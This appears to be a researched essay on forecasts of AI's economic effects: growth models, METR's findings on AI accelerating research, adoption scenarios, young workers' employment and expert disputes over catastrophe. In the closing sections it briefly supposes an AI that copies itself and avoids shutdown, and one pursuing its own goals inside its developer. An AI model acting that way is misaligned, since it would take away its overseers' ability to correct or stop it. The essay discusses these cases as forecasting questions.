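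This does not contradict Jones and Tonetti, in whose model growth also explodes once the last weak link is gone. Restrepo's result is about the long run and has no dates. His figures suggest that the long run was far off at the time. He puts the human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and all the world's computers at about 10²¹, or 1,000 to 100,000 brains. The world has added a great deal of computing since then, and AI may need far fewer operations than a brain to do the same job. Even so, it would take vastly more computing to do all of an economy's essential work.

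Much of the dispute is therefore about how soon AI can do the last tenth of the work. AI Frontiers describes two views. Acemoglu divides tasks into easy ones, where success is easy to measure, and hard ones, such as diagnosing a cough or teaching teenagers, where AI can at best imitate the average person. Korinek thinks difficulty varies continuously and AI will gradually learn to do harder tasks. Both views are capability forecasts, although they appear in arguments about growth.

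Jones and Tonetti give more varied examples of work that may resist automation for decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. Automating the rewiring depends only on whether a robot can do it, but parents will decide whether a machine may run the class, and a perfect robot footballer might not attract any fans. Even if people always had to do 3 percent of today's work, the ceiling on output with perfect complements would be 33 times today's level, which would allow growth of 26 percent a year for 15 years. Human work on that scale would limit how rich the world eventually becomes but would hardly affect a forecast for 2040.

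Growth figures may not show for a long time whether some tasks are permanently beyond AI. In Jones and Tonetti's slow forecast, growth follows almost the same path for the next 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or never do 3 percent of them. Wages could show the difference sooner. AI Frontiers suggests that if copywriters' pay falls while pay for nurses, teachers and tradespeople holds up, Acemoglu is right about hard tasks. If pay gaps between occupations narrow faster than retraining could explain, AI is moving into the hard tasks too.

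## When AI speeds up research, investment and its own adoption

Steam engines, dynamos and computers depended on people to pay for more of them, improve them and fit them into workplaces. Forecasts based on history assume AI will depend on people in the same way. Those who expect explosive growth reply that AI could do much of this itself. Its output could pay for more machines, and it could do the research that improves them and handle its own installation. In each case more AI would lead to more AI, so growth could accelerate in a way it never did with earlier technologies.

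### Machines that can replace workers

When production needs people, each extra machine adds less than the one before. A bakery with two bakers gains a lot from a second oven and almost nothing from a tenth. Because of these diminishing returns, a country can't grow ever faster simply by saving more. But if machines can do the baker's job too, the owner can buy ovens and bakers together, and the tenth pair adds as much as the first. Once machines can do all the work, growth follows a simple rule:

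growth of output ≈ (share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of machines) − share of machines that wear out each year

| Yearly output per dollar of machines | 20% reinvested, 5% wear out | 40% reinvested, 5% wear out | 40% reinvested, 20% wear out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.29 | 0.7% | 6.4% | −8.6% |
| $1 | 15% | 35% | 20% |
| $2 | 35% | 75% | 60% |

In the first row, machines and buildings are worth 3.5 years of output, as in Korinek and colleagues' model of the US economy. At that ratio, an economy run entirely by machines would barely grow if it reinvested a fifth of its output. Explosive growth also requires machines that are cheap relative to what they produce, such as an AI system that costs $50,000 to build and does $50,000 worth of work a year. Computer chips become obsolete within several years, so the last column may describe an AI economy better than the others.

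Korinek and Suh's figure of about 18 percent a year comes from a model of this kind, in which machines can do every task within 20 years. By the simple rule above, an economy would grow at 18 percent if its machines produced output worth their own price every year and it reinvested 23 percent of its output. In their model, workers are scarce relative to machines and wages stay high until automation passes a threshold, well before machines take over the last task. After that, workers are no longer scarce and wages collapse.

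Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, discuss GATE, the Epoch AI simulation that produced the highest estimate in Cunningham's collection. In GATE, machines can do more tasks as computing power and software improve, and the extra output pays for more computing. They found that surges in growth came more easily than they had expected. This result depends on investors spending early and on a huge scale. In the simulation, they put more than four times the share of output into computing that American companies put into data centres in 2026.

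Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, review the arguments for and against AI greatly speeding up economic growth. They find it plausible that growth would become about ten times faster once AI could broadly substitute for human labour, but do not think the evidence justifies high confidence. Their prediction holds when they vary several assumptions, including how long new machines take to build. They think regulation could prevent the acceleration, but only with lasting global coordination, despite strong incentives to use AI and the falling cost of training it.

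Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* explains that rapid automation can cause explosive growth even if some tasks still need people. These bottleneck tasks limit how large the economy can become, but not how quickly it reaches that size. If AI can at most double output, growth averages 4.7 percent a year when the doubling takes 15 years. When it takes five, growth is explosive, averaging 15 percent a year, but ends after those five years.

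These models assume that AI can cheaply replace workers across most of the economy. Someone who doubts this will happen by 2035 can accept the models and still forecast 3 percent growth.

### AI that does research

Economists usually describe research with an ideas production function. In the version that Korinek and colleagues use, it is:

growth of the stock of ideas = *ν* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(*φ* − 1)

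Here *A* is the stock of ideas, *R* is the amount of research and *ν* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and *φ* is below 1 if new ideas get harder to find as old ones accumulate. Korinek and colleagues set *λ* to 1 and *φ* − 1 to −2.86, based on a study by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and others. With these values, doubling the stock of ideas cuts the growth from a given amount of research to about a seventh.

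Steady growth therefore requires ever more research. The Foundation for American Innovation quotes a calculation from Bloom's study that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. With the exponent above, ideas grow in the long run at a bit more than a third of the rate at which research grows, so research would have to grow by about 29 percent a year for the stock of ideas to grow by 10 percent. No country could train scientists that fast, but a company with twice as many chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

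Tom Davidson's 2021 report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, describes a historical precedent for accelerating growth. Before about 1880, more ideas led to more output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas, so growth accelerated over the centuries. Then richer families began to have fewer children, and growth has been roughly constant since about 1900. Davidson argues that AI could restart this process, because a richer economy could build more AI researchers.

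Whether growth then keeps accelerating depends on what extra output can buy. It can buy machines and research, but not more people. If machines and workers keep fixed shares of income, growth accelerates without limit when:

capital's share of income + percentage rise in TFP, in the long run, from 1 percent more research > 1

In the model of Korinek and colleagues, capital's share is 0.4 today, and a permanent 1 percent rise in research eventually raises total factor productivity (TFP) by about 0.21 percent. These add up to 0.61, so doubling both machines and research would raise output by only 53 percent. Each round of reinvestment yields less than the last, and growth settles down. If machines did all the work, capital's share would be 1 and the sum would be 1.21. Doubling both would then raise output 2.3 times, which would allow a larger round of reinvestment next time. Growth starts to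 run away when capital's share passes 79 percent, because the sum then exceeds 1. Weak links make this threshold harder to reach, because spending moves back to the tasks that people still do.

A much smaller amount of automation may be enough. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model research in several industries, where progress in one makes research in the others more productive. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, explosive growth in the model requires AI to automate only 13 percent of tasks, if it does so equally across industries, and automating 8 percent is enough to double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in computer hardware research has about ten times the effect of automating one in producing final goods, because it has been much easier to keep finding ways to improve chips than to keep finding other kinds of ideas.

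If this is right, growth rates could provide little warning, since an economy would already be more than halfway to the threshold when its growth rate had only doubled. But the result assumes that the rest of the research process keeps up. Aghion and colleagues show that weak links can prevent explosive growth even when AI automates the production of ideas. Jones and Tonetti's slow forecast is an example, since machines take over research tasks in it too.

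### The measured speed-up of AI research

AI companies are the best place to look for early signs of this process, since their experiments run on computers. A METR team studied Anthropic for 11 weeks from August to October 2026, reviewing employee surveys and data on performance, computing and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

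The twofold estimate is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and outsiders can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

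Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company defines this as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

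The METR report led the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, to change its forecasts sharply. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expectations had barely changed. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

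Speeding up progress to 1.7 times its usual rate takes more than making researchers 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing for experiments. If researchers and computing mattered equally, and the company got no extra computing, its researchers would have to become about 2.9 times as productive to achieve this.

Lifland and colleagues estimated in several ways when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive. The term means AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give up its AI.

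| Method | Expected arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in self-reported gains in staff productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Compare gains in software research with scores on a general capability index | July or December 2027 |
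| Use their full model, keeping only runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 times | February 2027 |

All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development.

The dates share much of their evidence, so they aren't fully independent estimates. Several methods extend trends that have lasted about a year, and the full model relies directly on the 1.7 figure. That figure follows from METR's estimates that total acceleration is twofold and that AI's share of it is 80 percent. If total acceleration were 1.4 times, the lower estimate, AI's contribution would fall to about 1.3 times. The highest and lowest estimates would put it at 2.3 and 1.1. The evidence of a speed-up is good, but it doesn't support a date as precise as 2027. The straight-line methods are conservative in one respect, because they leave out any further speed-up as AI improves.

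Faster AI research would affect the wider economy mainly by producing more capable AI sooner. It would not by itself speed up research in medicine or materials, or lead firms to adopt the new models faster.

### AI that helps to install itself

If AI does the integration work that slowed the adoption of earlier technologies, each better model lowers the cost of adopting AI, including earlier models. More firms then adopt it, and their payments fund new models that are even easier to adopt.

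People who forecast both rapid AI progress and rapid growth have to explain why slow adoption wouldn't delay the growth. Adoption might speed up as AI improves, in which case highly capable AI wouldn't be used only in shallow ways for long. A hospital with an excellent diagnostic model might take years to redesign its records system around the model, but an AI system as good as the best hospital administrators and programmers could do much of that work in weeks.

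US data show no sign of this acceleration so far. Answers to the Census Bureau's old and new questions on AI use imply that firms are adopting it at the same speed as before, although the models of 2026 are far better than those of 2023. If better models were making adoption easier, it should have sped up. But this is weak evidence about agents, which only recently became good enough to do much integration work.

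AI also can't make regulators decide sooner or persuade managers to give up their departments. The adoption loop is therefore strongest in new firms and in firms that face few rules and use little physical equipment.

### Anthropic's scenarios

Anthropic's scenarios are the best way to test how much adoption matters, because Korinek and colleagues treat what AI can do and how widely people use it as separate inputs. The table shows the values for the start of 2030 that differ between the three scenarios. The cost savings are converted from the paper's logarithms.

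| Start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's human tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI when those tasks come up | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving each time | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of uses in which AI works alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 that AI automates | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results** | | | |
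| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Hulten's theorem implies that the gain in TFP is roughly 0.6 (labour's share of income) × the share of tasks × the frequency of use × the saving, measured in logarithms. In the substantial scenario this gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent. The three AI inputs rise by factors of 2.5, 3 and 2.7 from the modest to the extreme scenario. Each accounts for about a third of the gap, so the difference between the scenarios depends partly on what AI can do and partly on how people use it.

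GDP rises by much more than TFP because firms buy machines and computing to run the AI, which is a modest version of the investment loop. The size of this effect depends on how readily the economy supplies capital. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 21 percent higher when capital is hard to expand and 43 percent higher when any amount is available at the usual return. The first case, which is more pessimistic than the paper's standard one, would also push the average wage 9 percent below its path without AI.

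### Changing adoption while holding AI fixed

The published scenarios change every input at once, but the paper's equations also show the effect of changing adoption alone. In the next table, each row keeps a scenario's AI fixed, including how much it saves and how often it works alone, while the columns vary how often people use it. The calculation assumes that displaced workers find new jobs, so two of the figures are higher than the paper's.

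| GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | Used 20% of the time | Used 40% of the time | Used 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI of the modest scenario | +1.6% | +3.3% | +4.9% |
| AI of the substantial scenario | +4.3% | +8.9% | +13.8% |
| AI of the extreme scenario | +11.8% | +26.0% | +43.3% |

Tripling adoption roughly triples the gain, or slightly more than triples it with the most capable AI. If the extreme scenario's AI is used at the modest scenario's rate, it adds about 12 percent to GDP by 2030, which raises annual growth by roughly 3 points to about 5 percent. Someone who expects the most powerful AI that the paper considers, but slow adoption, can therefore arrive close to Moll and Imas' baseline.

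The paper assumes that AI is used for 10 percent of the relevant work in mid-2026 and that this share follows an S-curve. In the modest scenario, the share takes about 19 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent, within the usual historical range of 15 to 30 years. It takes almost 9 years in the substantial scenario and 6 in the extreme one. The substantial scenario's speed is close to that at which American firms are now starting to use AI. In the extreme scenario, people would have to hand over work about 50 percent faster than in the substantial one, which would probably require AI to do much of its own integration.

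How often AI works alone affects output less than it affects who benefits. If the share of uses in which AI works alone rises from 50 to 90 percent and the substantial scenario's other inputs stay the same, the GDP gain rises from about 7 to 10 percent. The gain in the average wage falls from about 2.6 to 1.2 percent, because more of the income goes to the owners of machines.

The American public seems to expect strong AI but only partial adoption. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 adults in August 2026. The median answers implied that AI would be able to do 44 percent of the economy's human tasks by 2030, nearly as much as in the extreme scenario, but that people would use it only 40 percent of the time. When the researchers put each person's answers into the model, the median result was GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI, and the middle half of the results ranged from 3 to 19 percent.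 Only 3,259 people answered all the questions the model needed, so the figures may not represent everyone.

### Why new ideas add so little by 2030

Faster research contributes almost nothing in any of the scenarios. By 2030, the stock of ideas exceeds its level without AI by 0.07 percent in the modest scenario, 0.20 percent in the substantial one and 0.61 percent in the extreme one. In the model, society spends a fixed share of GDP on research, so AI raises research by raising GDP. If GDP rises by 5 percent, research rises by 5 percent and yearly TFP growth goes from 1.00 to at most 1.05 percent. Research also takes decades to have its full effect. Even the extreme scenario's increase in research, if it lasted, would eventually make the stock of ideas only about 10 percent larger.

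This seems to contradict the work of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, who found 13 percent automation sufficient for explosive growth. In the extreme scenario, AI alone does about 27 percent of the economy's human tasks by 2030. The two papers, both co-written by Korinek, measure automation differently, but most of the difference in results comes from what the models leave out. In the scenarios, better ideas do not make AI more capable, because AI's progress is an input that the researchers choose. They say the assumed saving per task already includes any gains from AI improving itself. Physical work also still limits research, and the model stops in 2030.

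The small figures therefore don't show that AI research will have small effects, and Korinek and colleagues call them a probable lower bound. Anthropic writes that the extreme scenario would probably require self-improving AI. It also reports that more than one outside reviewer thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress, while other reviewers saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment. The model is more useful for showing the effect of AI capabilities and adoption than for explaining where the capabilities come from.

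### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas agree that nothing in growth theory rules out an explosion. They show that an ordinary textbook model produces one after a few innocent-looking changes, because automation removes labour as a limit. But they object that five things must all be true at once for growth to reach double digits in practice.

- Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
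- People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, instead of moving their money to things that still need people or scarce materials.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- No AI-driven cyber incidents destroy much economic value.
- Technology improves explosively because AI automates research.

The first assumption has the most support in the calculations above. If adoption stays at 20 percent, even the AI in the extreme scenario produces average growth of only about 5 percent a year. People who expect explosive growth reply that AI will speed up its own adoption, but the Census figures don't support this yet. Whether the second assumption holds depends on how large the bottlenecks are.

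The third is harder to dismiss than it may look. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, but workers' total income is only 0.5 percent higher. Almost all of the extra income goes to the owners of capital, who must spend or invest it for demand to keep up with output. The investment loop could supply some of that demand, because firms can buy one another's output to build more machines. But firms usually invest because they expect customers in the end, and Korinek and colleagues' model leaves out recessions caused by weak demand, so it can't show whether spending would keep up.

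Cyber incidents would have to destroy nearly 5 percent of GDP every year to bring growth down from 15 to 10 percent through direct damage alone. A single severe incident could have a larger effect by making firms and governments afraid to rely on AI.

The fifth assumption isn't strictly necessary. Growth reaches 15.4 percent in the extreme scenario even though growth in the stock of ideas rises only from 1.7 to 2.0 percent a year. But AI probably couldn't become that capable by 2030 without automating much of AI research, so a weaker version of the assumption still applies.

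The number of assumptions also makes double-digit growth look less likely than it is. If each had a 70 percent chance of being true and they were independent, all five would hold only 17 percent of the time. They aren't independent, since an AI good enough to automate research would probably also speed up adoption and improve robots. If all five depended only on how good AI becomes, the chance of all of them holding would be close to 70 percent. Moll and Imas assume that capabilities will explode and still doubt the other conditions, so they evidently think those conditions depend only weakly on capabilities.

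They suggest that people in the AI industry expect too much growth by extrapolating from their own surroundings. METR's findings fit this idea and its opposite equally well. AI companies have enormous computing budgets, staff who know the technology, and work that a computer can often check. If AI speeds up research there, other industries may later see similar gains, or AI companies may be the most favourable case.

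### Limits outside the laboratory

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the loops speed up the invention of AI methods, but that later stages limit AI's economic effects. The same reasoning applies to research in other fields. Suppose a drug takes ten years to reach patients, three for discovery and seven for clinical trials and approval. AI that made discovery instantaneous would shorten the wait by only 30 percent. It could also find many more drugs worth testing, but hospitals would need enough patients and staff to test them.

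The argument is weaker for AI research than for medicine, because AI experiments can often be run on a computer. A forecaster who expects AI research to advance quickly can therefore agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about how long AI will take to change hospitals.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that strong AGI within a decade would defeat their view, and self-improving AI is the most plausible route to it. If Lifland and colleagues are right, AI may be able to do all white-collar work before 2028, decades earlier than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Their capability forecast would then be wrong, but their case for slow diffusion would still need to be tested separately, by whether firms had handed most of that work to AI by 2030.

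## Consequences that do not wait for wide adoption

Slow adoption limits GDP growth because output depends on how much of the economy's work AI does. Other consequences depend on which workers lose out, or on what a few people do with the best models. Two forecasters can therefore agree that growth will stay near 3 percent and still disagree about how much AI will matter.

### Ordinary growth, fewer workers

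Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected that if AI progress is rapid, the economy will grow 3.5 percent a year in the late 2040s, more slowly than it did during the postwar boom. They expected larger changes in who works and who owns the country's wealth.

| Economists' median forecasts, United States | Latest figure | 2050, overall | 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% (2025) | 58.3% | 55% |
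| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 71.2% (2023) | 75% | 80% |
| Workers' share of output | 55.5% (2025) | 50% | 45% |
| Median household income, adjusted for inflation | $80,610 (2023) | $93,175 | $100,000 |
| Care and service jobs, share of the labour force | 46% (2025) | 52.5% | 57% |

Karger and colleagues see historical parallels for these figures too. The richest tenth held about 80 percent of wealth in the late 1930s, and labour force participation was low before women took paid jobs in large numbers. The second parallel is loose, because the official monthly participation rate has not fallen below 58 percent since records began in 1948, and many of the adults outside the labour force in the 1950s were married to a wage earner.

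Ageing explains part of the expected fall in labour force participation. Even with slow AI progress, economists expect a rate of 59.2 percent in 2050. The remaining 4.2 points are equivalent to about 11 million of today's adults, which the researchers round to 10 million. Unemployment hardly changes in these forecasts, at 5 percent overall and 6 percent with rapid progress, because the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. But in Anthropic's extreme scenario, unemployment reaches nearly 12 percent by 2030.

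Rapid progress would make the economy of 2050 about 25 percent larger than in the overall forecast. Based on the shares in the table, workers' total income would be about 13 percent higher and capital owners' total income about 38 percent higher. The median household would gain 7 percent. This calculation is rough because it combines median answers to separate questions, but it shows how a forecast of healthy growth can include a large shift in income away from workers.

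Economists are also much less sure about jobs than their median forecasts suggest. Their pooled forecasts give about a one in seven chance that, if AI progress is rapid, fewer than 45 percent of adults will be in the labour force in 2050.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most closely watched evidence that AI already affects jobs comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed set of firms that use the payroll company ADP and together employ between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could speed up.

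Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 percent. In the other three groups it rose by about 10 percent. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by 6 percent.

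The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. This could explain why it appeared long before any large gain in productivity. A firm has to reorganise before AI raises its output much, but it can leave a junior post unfilled at once, perhaps only because managers expect AI to do the job soon. The falls were largest in occupations where people mostly have the AI model Claude do tasks for them. The researchers found no similar pattern in occupations where people mostly use it as a helper.

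Critics offered other explanations. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap of 17.9 percentage points in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed groups. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates changed the gap only to 17.8 points, and leaving out technology firms also made little difference.

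Education is a more serious problem. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the gap to about 9 points. In a sample of firms that starts in 2021 instead of 2018, it fell to 6 points, which could be chance. None of the least exposed occupations has more than 35 percent graduates, so it is hard to separate the effect of AI from anything else that hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. The most exposed occupations had also boomed in 2020, and their relative position was already falling before ChatGPT. By November 2022 it had returned to its 2018–19 level, but it then kept falling for more than three years, which the end of a pandemic boom would not explain.

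The gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, with a margin of error that included zero, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. The ADP sample has too many large firms and leaves out start-ups, which may hire differently. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

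Karger and colleagues summarise several studies that found little effect of AI on the labour market. Gimbel and colleagues found that the mix of occupations in the United States has stayed broadly stable. Davis found that employment has lagged in the sectors most exposed to AI, but wages there have not fallen. Humlum and Vestergaard found that young people's employment fell in Denmark, as it did in the United States, but the Danish fall was not linked to firms' adoption of generative AI.

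The Danish result is the strongest evidence against AI as the cause, because if AI were the cause, the firms that use it should have cut back most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that comparing firms this way has problems: firms may stop hiring before they adopt AI, surveys measure adoption poorly, and adopters may take business from firms that then hire fewer people. AI probably explains some of the American gap, but the education and census figures make it hard to attribute all 19 percent to it.

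Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would barely show in national job figures. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups. If their numbers had kept pace, total employment would be at most 1.2 percent higher. Economists who look at the whole labour market, such as Carollo and colleagues, can therefore reasonably call AI's effects small, even though graduates looking for a first office job face a much worse market than in 2022.

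### Results that need only a few users

On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others limited access to their sites because they feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before repairs were made.

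A few people with AI models had forced website operators around the world to act within days. This happened even though most firms use AI lightly or not at all, because the flaws were in software they already had. The case doesn't show that AI attacks succeed on a large scale. SC Media UK reported that by October 26 attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks. People might also have found the flaws without AI.

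Damage from attacks like these can rise quickly without affecting GDP growth figures. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about twice as much as in 2022. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert expected losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The $24 billion difference is less than 0.1 percent of American GDP.

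AI's benefits to mathematics also need few users. Carollo and colleagues cite the 2026 resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem as a sign that AI is speeding up research. The problem is whether solutions to the equations for flowing liquids and gases can break down, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for an answer. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

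No company had to reorganise for any of this. An AI system has to produce a proof only once, and then any mathematician can use it. These results show how fast AI can add to knowledge where a proof is the finished product, but they are weak evidence of how fast that knowledge becomes useful. Engineers already used approximate computer solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations to design aircraft, and a proof about those equations doesn't make the aircraft cheaper. Someone who cares most about science may think AI has already transformed the world, while someone who watches GDP sees almost no change, because the national accounts value most research at what it costs to do.

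### The dispute over catastrophe

Disagreement about disaster has even less to do with growth. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI could destroy civilisation. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results and calls the two sides "skeptics" and "concerned". The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The eleven concerned were all specialists, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and by people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and gives much attention to AI risk.

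Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

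| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The project defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. Assuming a catastrophe requires such AI, the sceptics put the probability of catastrophe once powerful AI exists at about 0.13 percent. The concerned group put it at about 23 percent, some 170 times as high. On these numbers, almost all of the disagreement is about the impact of powerful AI.

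Some of the disagreement was about capability. Sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still need people. They expected AI that far exceeds people at everything to take much longer to arrive. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

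More discussion would probably not have closed the gap, since each group could already summarise the other's arguments well. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention AI got from policymakers and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4, not to anything the sceptics had said. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a paper on group decisions, cites Robert Aumann's proof that perfectly rational people with the same starting beliefs cannot knowingly disagree, but these two groups started from different beliefs. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group reasoned that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with many large mammals.

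The participants also looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would bring the groups' views closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the near-term economic effects of AI didn't seem to be strong cruxes, so a boom or a slump by 2030 would have changed few minds about the danger.

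Later results have not settled who was right. The Forecasting Research Institute had run a larger forecasting tournament in 2022, and it has since checked the 38 questions whose answers are known. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* shows that both superforecasters and domain experts underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7 percent to the progress that AI made on four benchmarks, and domain experts 24.6 percent. This counts against superforecasters' judgement of AI progress, but people who were more accurate on the short-term questions did not hold systematically different views about long-term risk.

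In May and June 2026 the institute asked its expert panel about a less extreme disaster, in which AI kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. Beliefs about capability therefore make a large difference to forecasts of catastrophe, whereas rapid progress adds only about a percentage point to the median economist's growth forecast.

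The median expert on the panel gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave a 70 percent chance, though they doubt that AI will cause extinction. The public gave 35 percent.

### Whether one user is enough

Narayanan and Kapoor apply their argument about deployment to safety as well as growth. They hold that AI does harm when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it, which gives companies, regulators and the public many chances to intervene. They don't think anyone can predict or prevent every harm, so they recommend resilience, meaning institutions that can respond quickly to harms nobody foresaw. They also think people can keep AI systems under control without first ensuring that the systems share human goals. They write that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap,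 so a reader can accept one and reject the other.

People who worry about catastrophe answer that growth depends on how much the average firm uses AI, while the worst harm may depend on the most reckless user. In a related problem called the unilateralist's curse, an action that affects everyone becomes likely when many groups can each take it, even if most of them think it unwise. If 100 groups have access to a dangerous model and each has a 1 percent chance of misusing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent. With ten groups, it is just under 10 percent. Restricting access would therefore reduce the risk a great deal, but slow adoption by ordinary firms would reduce it much less, since most of them were never going to misuse the model.

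How much harm one user can do with AI depends on what else they need. Someone who wants to release a dangerous virus still needs materials and a laboratory, and governments can restrict access to both. Someone who attacks software may need only an internet connection. An AI system that pursued its own goals inside the company that built it could cause harm before anyone outside the company used it.

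Slow diffusion can also make harm worse, because defences spread slowly too. Attackers can succeed as long as any target remains unprotected. If a million websites share a flaw and their owners repair 95 percent of them within a week, 50,000 are still vulnerable. A hospital that takes years to adopt a diagnostic model may also be slow to install a security update. The institute's 2026 panel broadly agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a much larger one.

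Governments can quickly restrict access to some models. On June 12, 2026, the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which the company had already released. A government can do this when a model runs on its developer's servers, but it could not recall a model whose files thousands of people had already downloaded.
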